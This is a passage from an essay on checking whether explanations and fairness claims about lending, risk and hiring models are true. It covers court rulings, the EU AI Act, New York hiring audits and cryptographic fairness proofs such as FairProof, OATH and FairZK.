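### What local experts can see

Advocates of readable models can also argue that local experts can see which part of a model no longer fits. The score tables that Wang and colleagues made for Broward and Kentucky show how this might work. Each gives one point for every statement that is true of the defendant:

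| Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or under | At least two prior arrests |
| At least four prior misdemeanour charges | At least three prior arrests |
| Charged within the last three years | At least five prior arrests |

In both places, a score of 0 means a 12% chance of reoffending, 2 means 50% and 3 means 73%. A 25-year-old whose only previous arrest and charge were last year would score 2 in Broward and 0 in Kentucky. A 50-year-old with five arrests, all more than three years ago and none for a misdemeanour, would score 0 in Broward and 3 in Kentucky.

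A court official in Kentucky who received the Broward table could question the point it adds for being 31 or under. In Broward, reoffending is most common between 18 and 29, but in Kentucky it peaks in the early to mid 30s. The official could raise this without access to the Broward data. With a random forest, she would first need another method to find out how the model used age.

She would still need to be careful about generalizing the lesson. Wang and colleagues say that none of their Kentucky score tables use age, but the tables they print for violent crimes and felonies both do. Age therefore seems to matter less in Kentucky for some predictions, but not all.

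Engineers have gone further and repaired a readable model by hand. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) deals with lateral spreading, in which an earthquake makes the ground slide sideways. The researchers looked for parts of the model's curves that contradicted what engineers know, fitted new curves to the parts they trusted, and used those curves instead. They then adjusted the terms that combined two inputs so that they matched the new curves. They corrected the curves only for inputs that had a clear physical meaning and strongly influenced the predictions.

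This supports the claim that experts can find and replace a faulty part, but the task was easier than it would be in lending. Physics often determines whether a curve should rise or fall, while no comparable law determines how repayment should vary with age. The study also wasn't about fairness. A stronger test would be to give local loan officers a model from another town and see whether they could identify the rules that treat one group badly. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's weights corrected its worst mistake less often, which suggests that some officers would miss those rules.

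Local knowledge also has limits in the second town. A loan officer who remembers the factory closure could see that the rule about recent defaults will reject reliable borrowers, but the lender would still have to count how many of those borrowers belong to each group.

People who use opaque models can find out in other ways why a model no longer fits. Schrouff and colleagues used statistical tests to show which parts of the data had changed. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compares a model's results on outside patients who resemble its original patients with its results on those who don't. This can show that a model that seems to fail at another hospital works well for patients like its original ones. Both methods need data from the new place, whereas the official in Kentucky could question the age rule before the court had used the model on anyone.

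## Who can check that an explanation is true?

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. She asked the agency for an explanation, and the information it gave her, including a score, showed very good credit. The Court of Justice of the European Union describes her case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). She could see that something was wrong, but she couldn't tell whether the agency had described its model badly or had described a different calculation from the one that counted against her.

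Verifying an explanation can involve three separate checks:

1. The explanation matches the model. If the lender says that income decided the case, income really did decide it.
2. The model that the lender shows is the one it uses.
3. The fairness claim holds for the people affected. If the lender says that it approves both groups equally often, its decisions bear this out.

Toreini and colleagues object that no trusted authority verifies explanations, but they don't distinguish between these checks, even though someone who can do one often can't do the others.

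### What a published rule list settles

If the lender publishes its complete rule list, anyone can make the first check, because the list is the explanation. An applicant can apply the rules to her own details and see which one decides her case.

The second check is harder, because outsiders can't see what runs on the lender's computers. Suppose the lender secretly uses another model that gives a different decision in 3% of cases. An applicant who redoes her own calculation has a 3% chance of finding a mismatch. If 100 applicants do the same, the chance that at least one finds a mismatch is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

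These spot checks work only if applicants know all the inputs. Most people know their age and income, but few could reproduce the 130 or so facts on a COMPAS form. One mismatch proves little, since the lender may have mistyped something. Applicants have no better test without a cryptographic commitment, which would stop the lender from swapping the model unnoticed.

The list doesn't help with the third check because it doesn't contain each group's approval rate. To confirm those rates, a checker needs a record of everyone who applied, including each person's group, and some assurance that the lender has left nobody out. The lender can't publish those records without exposing its applicants' finances. So even a lender with a completely public model needs someone both sides trust to examine the data, or a technical substitute.

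### One applicant with one explanation

A lender that keeps its model secret can still explain each decision. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) examines what applicants can learn from such explanations. It compares the lender to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but gives another reason, such as white shoes. A person he rejects can confirm that his own shoes are white, but not that the bouncer rejects everyone in white shoes.

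In their formal argument, Le Merrer and Trédan divide the facts about a person into legitimate ones, such as income, and discriminatory ones, such as sex. They call a model legitimate if changing only the discriminatory facts never changes its decision. An applicant receives a decision and an explanation that mentions only legitimate facts, and she can check that both fit her own case.

For any decision a lender makes about an applicant, half of all possible legitimate models would have made the same one. This is because each legitimate model has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two agrees with the decision she received. A dishonest lender can therefore reject her because of her sex and then explain one of these legitimate models instead of the one it used. The explanation would fit everything she can observe, so no single explanation can rule out discrimination,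 however detailed it is.

### Comparing several applicants

The rejected man learns more if he sees someone else in white shoes walk in. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they have the same legitimate details but receive different decisions. A legitimate model never produces such a pair, while a discriminatory model always produces at least one, because otherwise the discriminatory details would never change a decision. A complete search would therefore always expose the discrimination, but it might mean trying every possible applicant.

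Researchers tested how long a search might take with the German Credit data, which describes 1,000 bank customers. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict who was a bad risk. They then took 50 customers and replaced some of each person's details with those of each of the other 49, which produced 2,450 altered profiles. Four details counted as discriminatory: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner.

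| Details replaced | Share of decisions that changed | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding a change |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

The last column is calculated from the second. If a share *q* of pairs reveals a change, the probability that none of *n* random pairs reveals it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers, from 160 to 2,555, but these correspond to 99.9% confidence rather than the 99% they state.

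They conclude that these results undermine the whole idea of explaining a remote model to its users. This is convincing for a single applicant, who can't submit 107 pairs of loan applications, but less convincing for a regulator or a campaign group. Arcuschin and colleagues ran far more comparisons when they looked for hidden biases in language models. Access is a bigger obstacle for outsiders, since a lender can limit queries or ban people who send too many. Even if a search finds no discrimination, some may remain.

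Real applicants also have difficulty comparing their letters, because two applicants rarely match in every detail that a lender may legitimately consider. Definite explanations make the comparison easier. "We reject everyone with an income below £25,000" is false if the lender has approved anyone with a lower income, however else that person differs. "Income was the most important factor in your case" is so vague that no other applicant's result could contradict it.

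A definite explanation can also be true and still leave out the discrimination. Suppose the lender tells a woman that it would have approved her with £3,000 more income. She could test this by reapplying after a pay rise, and it might be correct. But she wouldn't learn that a man with the same record would have needed only £1,000 more. *Fairwashing* (2019) showed in experiments on real datasets that an unfair model can be given an explanation that makes it look fair.

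### Concepts that carry hidden information

An inspector with access to the model can test as many pairs as she likes. She can also read the reasons directly if the model is a rule list, but with a self-explaining network she still has to find out whether the parts people can see mean what their labels suggest.

Concept bottleneck models make decisions from estimates of named concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that training often encodes extra information about the input in these estimates, known as information leakage, because this makes the predictions more accurate. The decision then depends partly on information that the concept names don't describe.

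*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), the network had to decide whether a digit was odd or even using only two concepts. Suppose these are "this is a 4" and "this is a 5". Truthful yes-or-no answers would identify those two digits, but the network would have to guess on the other eight, so it would be right about 60% of the time.

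But the network's answers are numbers between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than a yes or no. A handwritten 9 may look slightly like a 4, while a 0 looks nothing like one. The second stage can use these small differences to recognise digits that neither concept covers.

A lender's model might score "steady income" at about 0.70 for members of one group and 0.74 for equally steady earners in another. An applicant who saw 0.70 would think it described her income. But the model's second stage could use the gap to treat the two groups differently, even though no concept is labeled as group membership.

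Mahinpei and colleagues found that rounding every concept to yes or no doesn't reliably solve the problem, since even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the images. Ten such concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, enough to distinguish many applicants.

To reduce information leakage, some researchers suggest training the network so that each concept carries as little information as possible about the others. But they concede that a single concept could still encode several independent facts. Other researchers propose GlanceNets, a design they describe as leak-proof. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage, so researchers don't agree on whether to remove it.

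An inspector can at least look for leakage, which appears as extra structure in the values that a concept takes across many cases. If "steady income" should be a yes or no but its values form four clusters, she has a reason to ask what the extra clusters represent. An applicant who sees only her own value can't make this check.

### Prototypes that don't match

Prototype networks such as ProtoPNet raise a similar doubt, because the user sees parts of photographs while the network compares unlabelled numbers. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) manipulated such networks to test how reliable the pictures are. A network can identify birds while its explanations compare them with cars.

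Anyone would notice that mismatch. It would be much harder to catch a network comparing a woodpecker's head with the wrong part of another woodpecker. Baniecki and Biecek cite a 2024 benchmark by Sacha and colleagues that measures a related fault, in which the explanation marks a different part of the picture from the one that produced the score.

An inspector could search the training photographs for the patch nearest to each prototype and see if she gets the same pictures, but she would need those photographs as well as the model.

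Rule lists have neither of these problems, since a condition such as "aged 21 to 23" means the same to the reader as it does in the calculation. This is a strong reason to prefer a transparent-by-design model to a self-explaining one when nobody is available to inspect the model.

### What happened to CK

In Europe, courts and data protection authorities can examine a company's model. CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how it had reached her score. The company challenged the order in court and argued that it did not have to tell her more because of trade secrets.

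In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The company had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The City Council of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the decision, but it declined to on the grounds that the company had already done enough, even though the company had given her no further information since the decision.

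CK challenged the city council's refusal in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation. Those scores would have let her make the kind of comparison that Le Merrer and Trédan recommend.

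The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR requires. In February 2025 the EU court ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The company doesn't have to disclose its full algorithm. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

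If a company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

The words "actually applied" cover the first two checks, since an explanation of some other calculation would not meet that requirement. But the Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to tell if the explanation was accurate, and whether the authority must verify it independently when secrets are involved. The ruling does not give her that ability. It requires the authority to weigh interests, but not to test the explanation against the model. Authorities do have the power to run such a test,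 because the GDPR lets them demand any information they need for their work.

The ruling came more than five years after the Austrian court's decision, and at that point the company still owed CK an explanation. Her case did not involve the third check, because it concerned one person's score, not how the model treats groups.

### Do trade secrets prevent checking?

Toreini and colleagues' last objection is that disclosure exposes company assets. This is a good argument against making a lender publish everything, but a weaker one against showing the model to an official. Members and staff of data protection authorities are bound by professional secrecy even after they leave. In trade secret lawsuits, EU rules let judges restrict documents and hearings to a small group of people, and the Vienna court looked to these rules as a possible template.

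Some of what lenders call secret may also not qualify as a trade secret. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is not generally known in the trade, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. In the interviews about fair lending, one firm defended its inputs as common practice, and a lender that does this can hardly claim that they are secret. It has a better case for its exact weights and cut-offs.

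The objection remains strong if the lender doesn't trust the checker. Toreini and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal for a third party that would calculate fairness for a company and might see sensitive data and even the model's parameters. They call it a big assumption that this party would never misuse what it saw. Professional secrecy makes misuse less likely, but a model could still leak through a careless official or a stolen laptop.

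### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), creates another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one for credit scoring or hiring. People seriously affected by the decision can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right applies even when a person makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those a machine makes alone.

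Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the start date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The European Union amended the Act shortly before then and postponed many of the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A summary by the law firm Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, confirms that dates the amendment doesn't address are unchanged.

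Even so, the right may not help many people yet. The EU postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. The amended Act also appears to exempt high-risk systems already in use when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender with an old model might therefore avoid Article 86 for years, although the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated decisions.

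Under Article 86, the lender writes the explanation and doesn't have to show the model to anyone else. The article doesn't appoint anyone to check the explanation. Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law request documents about a system through the national authority that supervises AI. But the duty to write technical documentation has also been postponed, so these bodies may find little to request before December 2027.

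The amendment could also complicate the third check. To measure how a model treats ethnic or religious groups, a lender needs to know who belongs to them, and EU law gives such data special protection. A new Article 4a allows companies to use it for detecting and correcting bias, but only if no other party receives or gains access to it. This seems to rule out handing the records to an outside auditor, so outsiders would have to trust the lender's own measurement of the gap.

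### New York's hiring audits

New York City started with the third check. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, and *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first attempt at an auditing regime for commercial machine-learning systems. Employers that use automated tools in employment decisions must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tools, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

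*Null Compliance* (2024) calls these audits "disparate impact studies" because they measure only one kind of bias and cover only race and gender. To compare outcomes, an auditor needs the tool's results and each candidate's group, but not the model itself. An employer could therefore publish an accurate audit and still give every rejected candidate a false explanation.

An audit can also miss a gap if many candidates don't state their race. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 white candidates and 90 of 200 black candidates, and another 300 candidates didn't state their race. The known selection rates are 50% and 45%, so their ratio is 0.90. This is above 0.8, the level below which American employment regulators suspect discrimination.

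Suppose that 100 of the unrecorded candidates were black and the tool selected 10 of them, while the other 200 were white and it selected 50. The true selection rates are then 300 out of 700 white candidates (43%) and 100 out of 300 black candidates (33%), and the ratio is only 0.78. The published figure was therefore misleading, even though the auditor calculated it correctly.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to make sure employers comply. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of its first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's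 team looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found only one.

According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled most when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit. As a result, candidates often didn't know that a tool had screened them. A system that relies on employers to disclose this information works least well against employers with the most to hide.

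The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, says the department now has more money and staff, a new research division for investigations that rely on data, and a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The note lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and predicts tougher enforcement. It would take another review like the Comptroller's to show whether the department now finds the violations it used to miss. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

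### Is there still no trusted authority?

Toreini and colleagues' 2023 claim that no authority exists was too strong even then, if taken literally. European data protection authorities could already demand information about a company's model, and New York's auditing law had just taken effect. Later rulings and laws have weakened the claim further.

To be trusted, a verifier needs to be acceptable to both the lender and its applicants. Dun & Bradstreet fought the Austrian authority's order in court, and the city council that should have enforced the result accepted the company's word. A job applicant in New York had little reason to rely on a department that found one possible violation where state auditors found 17.

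Toreini and colleagues also compare fairness auditing with tax auditing, where accountants have recognised qualifications and established procedures, and they find nothing equivalent for AI. This argument has held up well. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk systems. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, and it covers how companies manage quality. Without agreed rules like those accountants use, someone who audits a lender's model in Europe still has to decide which fairness measure to use and how large a gap is acceptable.

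The existing checkers also cover different parts of the problem. European authorities and courts can make the first two checks, but in CK's case they acted only because she pursued her complaint for years. New York's auditors make the third check every year, but only for employment decisions and only by race and gender. A lender that wanted all three checks would have to hire an auditor itself and persuade applicants to trust someone it was paying.

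## Can a cryptographic proof replace the trusted verifier?

A cryptographic proof can do part of a trusted verifier's job by showing that a lender carried out a calculation correctly on a model that nobody else has seen. Applicants still have to trust whoever supplied the records used in the calculation, because the proof can't show that those records are true.

### Sealing a model and proving things about it

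If the lender wants to keep its model secret but also promise to use the same model for everyone, it can publish a commitment. For example, it can put the model and a long random number through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, say a commitment must be *hiding*, so that it reveals nothing about the model, and *binding*, so that the lender can't find a second model that fits the same commitment. The random number is especially important for a readable model, because without it a competitor could hash millions of plausible short rule lists until one gave the lender's string.

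The commitment fixes the model but doesn't show whether it is fair. The lender needs a zero-knowledge proof to show that. With such a proof, the lender can always convince a checker of a true claim but can almost never convince them of a false one. The checker learns nothing about the model beyond whether the claim holds.

One of the simplest zero-knowledge proofs, by Claus Schnorr, shows how this is possible. The lender publishes *h* = *g*ˣ and proves that it knows the secret number *x* without revealing it. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number. If the prime is large enough, nobody can work out *x* from *h*. In a toy version with the prime 23, *g* = 2 and *x* = 7, the lender publishes *h* = 13, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 13.

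1. The lender picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The checker replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The lender sends 4 − 3 × 7 = −17. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so this is the same as 5.
4. The checker calculates 2⁵ × 13³ and gets a remainder of 16, the number from the first step.

The numbers match because the secret cancels out. If *k* is the random number and *c* the challenge, then *g*ᵏ⁻ᶜˣ × *h*ᶜ = *g*ᵏ. A lender that didn't know *x* could prepare for one challenge in advance, but it would have only a 1 in 11 chance of guessing the right one, and practically no chance with realistic numbers. The checker can't recover *x* from the reply, because the lender hides it with a random number that it uses only once. The lender can also compute the challenge by hashing its own first message, then publish the whole proof for anyone to check later.

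Proofs about models are much longer, but they give the same kind of assurance. Luck and colleagues describe how a complete certification would work. The lender first proves to an auditor that the sealed model meets a fairness limit. Then, with every decision, the lender gives the applicant a proof that the sealed model produced that decision. This second proof establishes that the lender is using the certified model, which spot checks by applicants can't do reliably.

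### Earlier ways to audit a secret model

Before using cryptographic proofs, researchers tried other ways to audit a model without publishing it. The simplest was to show everything to a trusted third party. Kilbertus and colleagues (2018) proposed that the lender and a regulator compute jointly on hidden data. Each client splits her protected attribute into two random-looking pieces and sends one to the lender and the other to the regulator, so neither learns it. The lender and regulator then train a fair logistic regression together, and the regulator can later check the lender's decisions against it. Segal and colleagues (2021) used similar tools to certify a finished model. Park and colleagues (2022) ran the audit inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, which requires special hardware.

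*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) points out that the method of Segal and colleagues needs encrypted computation with every client, which makes it hard to use on a large scale. Toreini and colleagues object instead that only the regulator takes part in the fairness calculation, so nobody else can verify it. They wanted a protocol whose result anyone could check.

### Eight cases and a public total

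Toreini and colleagues designed a protocol, Fairness as a Service, that uses ideas from electronic voting, where people need to check a total without seeing the individual votes. It sorts applicants into eight cases by group, true outcome and decision, and gives each case a number. The table shows the numbers for a dataset of four people and how the 200 applicants in the lender's first town would fall into the cases.

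| Case | Group | Would repay? | Approved? | Number, for four people | Lender's applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No | No | 1 | 35 |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes | 8 | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No | 64 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | Yes | Yes | 512 | 45 |
| 5 | 1 | No | No | 4,096 | 64 |
| 6 | 1 | No | Yes | 32,768 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | Yes | No | 262,144 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 2,097,152 | 24 |

Each number is 2ᵐ times the one before, where *m* is the smallest whole number that makes 2ᵐ larger than the number of people. For four people *m* is 3, so the numbers grow by a factor of 8. If one person is in case 1, two are in case 4 and one is in case 8, the total is

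1 + 2 × 512 + 2,097,152 = 2,098,177.

Anyone who knows the total can recover the counts by writing it in base 8, as 10002001. The digits, read from right to left, give one person in case 1, two in case 4 and one in case 8. No other set of counts gives this total, because there are only four people and a base-8 digit can hold any count up to 7.

The lender has to publish the total without publishing anyone's case, so it adds a mask to each person's number. It chooses a secret number for each person. The mask is that number multiplied by the difference between the sum of the secret numbers before it and the sum of those after it. With the secret numbers 3, 5, 2 and 4, the calculation goes like this:

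| Person | Case number | Mask | Masked number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 × (0 − 11) = −33 | −32 |
| Second | 512 | 5 × (3 − 6) = −15 | 497 |
| Third | 512 | 2 × (8 − 4) = 8 | 520 |
| Fourth | 2,097,152 | 4 × (10 − 0) = 40 | 2,097,192 |

The masks add up to zero because the product of any two secret numbers appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The masked numbers add up to 2,098,177, the same total as before. The small masks in this example hide very little, but real ones are very large random numbers.

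The real protocol also puts each masked number in an exponent, as in Schnorr's proof. Multiplying the sealed values together cancels the masks and leaves *g* raised to the power of the total. The auditor can't read the total directly, so they have to try possible sets of counts until one fits. There are 330 possibilities for four people, but about 2⁶⁹ for the 3,166 medical records in the researchers' test. For a dataset of that size, the model's owner declares the counts and the auditor checks that they give the published result, a check that false counts would fail.

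A cheating owner might also seal a number that isn't on the list, such as one that would make a single person count fifty times. To prevent this, the owner attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that each sealed number is one of the eight permitted ones without revealing which.

An auditor still has to turn the counts into rates, and the formulas Toreini and colleagues published for this contain a mistake. They divide a group's approvals by the size of the whole dataset instead of the size of the group. If a lender approves 150 of 300 people in one group and 50 of 100 in the other, the demographic parity ratio should be 1, but their formula gives 3. For the lender's 200 applicants, the demographic parity ratio is still correct because the two groups are equally large, but the equal opportunity ratio is wrong because different numbers of people in each group would repay. The formula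 gives 45 / 24, or about 1.88, when the correct ratio is 0.90 / 0.80, or about 1.13. The journal version of the protocol repeats the formulas. The mistake is easy to fix because the eight counts are public and anyone can redo the division.

The test took about 15 hours on a laptop. Preparing sealed values and proofs for all eight cases of every record took nearly 13 of those hours, and the owner can do this before training the model. At the same speed, the test would take about 20 days for 100,000 applicants.

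### What the lender could still fake

The proofs show that every sealed value is valid and that the total is correct, but not that the lender put people in the right cases. In the first town, the lender approves 45 of the 50 people in group 0 who would repay and 24 of the 30 in group 1, a gap of 10 percentage points. If it sealed three of the other six in group 1 as approved, it would appear to have approved 27 of the 30, the gap would vanish, and every proof would still pass.

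Toreini and colleagues explicitly assume that the owner reports its data and predictions honestly. They call this reasonable because dishonesty would go against the purpose of taking part in an audit. That reasoning is hard to accept when a lender takes part because it wants a good result. They also suggest a partial remedy, in which the verifier supplies test cases whose true outcomes the lender doesn't control.

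The protocol also cannot verify which model made the predictions. Its main advantage is that it works with any model, because the model plays no part in it. But this means the owner never commits to a model, so a lender could pass the audit with one and assess its applicants with another.

In the journal version, independent volunteers do the reporting instead of the owner. They apply to the model as if they were ordinary users. Each volunteer seals a record of her group, the decision she received and the decision she should have received. A central service adds up the sealed values and publishes the total, which anyone can check. The owner can't falsify the records, and it can't give the volunteers special treatment unless it can recognise them.

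But the new design assumes that the volunteers report honestly and that the central service correctly confirms their identities. In the mortgage example, the volunteers use a list of eligibility criteria to decide what answer they should have received. This measures whether the lender follows its criteria, not whether it approves people who would repay. The volunteers may also differ from the people who normally apply. Even if they were a random sample of applicants, with 500 in each group and approval rates near 50%, the measured gap could easily be 6 points too high or too low.

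### Proofs that include the model

Other systems make the model part of the proof. One of the first, Confidential-PROFITT, proves that the owner trained a decision tree or random forest with a particular algorithm that limits unfairness. Franzese and colleagues say it doesn't work with other models or training methods. For each applicant, the lender needs a separate proof that the certified trees made the decision.

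Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, give each applicant a certificate of her own. They use a different idea of fairness, individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people alike. The certificate is a distance *ε*. It guarantees that anyone whose other details are within *ε* of hers would get the same decision, whatever their sex or race. The method works roughly as follows:

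1. It sets the protected attribute to one of its possible values, such as "woman", and leaves the applicant's other details as they are.
2. It finds how far those other details could change before the decision might change.
3. It repeats this for every other value, and reports the smallest distance.

To save time, the method calculates a lower bound on the distance instead of the exact distance, so the model may be fairer than the certificate shows.

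Le Merrer and Trédan showed that a lender can reject a woman because of her sex and give her an explanation that fits everything she can observe. If she has this certificate and it shows any distance above zero, she knows that changing her sex alone would not have changed the decision. But the certificate treats proxies as ordinary details, so it can miss a large gap in approval rates between groups, as can tests that change one attribute of an application.

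The system handles only small, fully connected neural networks of a common type. On a set of German credit records, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average, so certificates for 10,000 applicants would take about eight days on the same computer.

### Auditing real decisions

Franzese and colleagues designed OATH to measure group fairness on the decisions that clients actually receive. It works in three stages:

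1. The lender commits to a model and proves that it meets a fairness limit on data that the lender chose.
2. Each applicant gets a decision in the usual way and sends the auditor a sealed record of her details and the result. This takes about 0.23 seconds.
3. Later, the lender proves that the gap across all the recorded decisions is below the limit. The auditor picks a random sample from each group, and the lender proves that the committed model made those decisions and that its records match the ones the applicants sealed.

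The sample makes cheating risky. Changing one record in a group of *N* people shifts that group's approval rate by at most 1/*N*. To shift the measured gap by *ε*, the lender therefore has to tamper with at least a share *ε*/2 of one group's records. If the auditor samples *ν* records from each group, the chance of catching the lender is at least

1 − (1 − *ε*/2)^*ν*.

With 3,800 records checked from each group, a lender that hid one percentage point would escape detection about 5 times in a billion. Franzese and colleagues say at one point that 1,000 records per group would be enough for this, but their formula puts the chance of escape at that sample size at about 7 in 1,000. The required sample doesn't grow with the number of applicants, so auditing a million people takes no more of these checks than auditing 100,000.

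OATH assumes that applicants describe themselves truthfully and that neither the lender nor the auditor invents applicants. It also meets the fairness limit by giving each group its own cut-off score. Two applicants with the same score could get different decisions because of their group, and FairProof would give them a certificate of zero. The two systems can give different results for the same model because they measure different kinds of fairness, and a cryptographic proof can't determine which kind a lender should prove.

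### A fast proof of a loose limit

FairZK, by Zhang and Dong and others, avoids individual records altogether. It calculates a fairness score from the model's weights and a few statistics about the population, which might come from a census. For a logistic regression, the score is

¼ |*w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ| + ½ (|*w*₁|*m*₁ + … + |*w*ₙ|*m*ₙ).

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight on an input, *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two groups' averages for that input, and *m*ᵢ is the largest distance between any person's value and their own group's average. The score is an upper limit on the gap between the groups' average predictions.

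The limit is too loose to be much use as a guarantee. Suppose a lender's model has weights of 0.8 on income and −0.5 on missed payments, both on a standard scale. The groups' averages differ by 0.5 and −0.2, and the largest distances from the average are 3 and 4. The first part of the score is 0.125 and the second is 2.2, for a total of about 2.3. But a gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1, so the lender would have proved something true of every model.

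This also happened in practice, where all 18 models that Zhang and Dong tested scored above 1. They acknowledge that the score is only an indication. It usually fell when they made a model fairer, but it can't be used to compare models across settings. A model for German credit with a gap of 2.1 percentage points scored 8.80, while a model for the COMPAS data with a gap of 23.2 points scored 8.08. They suggest comparing a secret model's score with those of public models of the same design.

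Average predictions also differ from approval rates. If everyone in one group has a 51% predicted chance of repaying and everyone in the other has 49%, the averages differ by only two percentage points. But a lender that approves anyone above 50% would approve everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

FairZK took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a neural network with 47 million parameters. Zhang and Dong estimate that OATH would take 115 days for a slightly smaller network, but its proof would cover a million real decisions and establish the actual size of the gap between groups.

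### Proving that an explanation is genuine

ExpProof (2025), built by some of the researchers behind FairProof, lets a lender prove that it correctly ran a version of LIME on its sealed model to produce the explanation it gave an applicant. Such a proof could have helped the Austrian customer who couldn't tell whether the credit agency had described the calculation it used.

She could not have learned from the proof whether LIME's explanation was good. In the heart attack study, LIME's lists of the ten most important inputs each had about four wrong. ExpProof would still have certified those lists, because they came from running LIME as intended.

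The systems compare as follows:

| System | What it proves | Models | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness as a Service | The counts match the sealed records | Any, because it leaves the model out | About 15 hours for 3,166 records |
| Confidential-PROFITT | The owner used a fair training algorithm | Decision trees and random forests | About 0.0005 seconds per decision, plus a proof of each decision |
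| FairProof | Similar people would get the same decision as this applicant | Small neural networks | 1.17 minutes per applicant |
| OATH | The gap across real decisions is below a limit | Any that gives a score, if a proof of its predictions exists | 0.23 seconds per applicant, plus about 83 minutes for an audit of a logistic regression |
| FairZK | A fairness score from weights and statistics | Logistic regression and neural networks | 3 to 6 milliseconds for logistic regression, 343 seconds for 47 million parameters |

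Several of these proofs are model-specific, which is also Toreini and colleagues' objection to explainable designs. A lender that replaced a random forest with a neural network would have to give up Confidential-PROFITT. OATH is more flexible, but it relies on a separate proof that the model made each prediction, and someone has to build that proof for each kind of model.

### Testing on people the lender hasn't seen

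In July 2026, Luck and colleagues reported that six of nine certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable, because a property proved on one dataset need not hold on fresh data. Their remedy is to test the model on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The order of the steps is what ensures this:

1. The lender commits to its model.
2. The auditor then draws a random sample of people from the population and sends it to the lender.
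3. The lender proves that the sealed model meets the limit on this sample.

Since the lender has already committed to its model when it sees the sample, it can't adjust the model to suit it.

The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose the auditor wants a model that is wrong about at most 5% of people, and allows a margin *δ* for chance. The model passes if it is wrong about at most 5% + *δ* of the sample. Luck and colleagues show that a model which meets the 5% target fails with a probability of at most

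2*e*^(−2*nδ*²),

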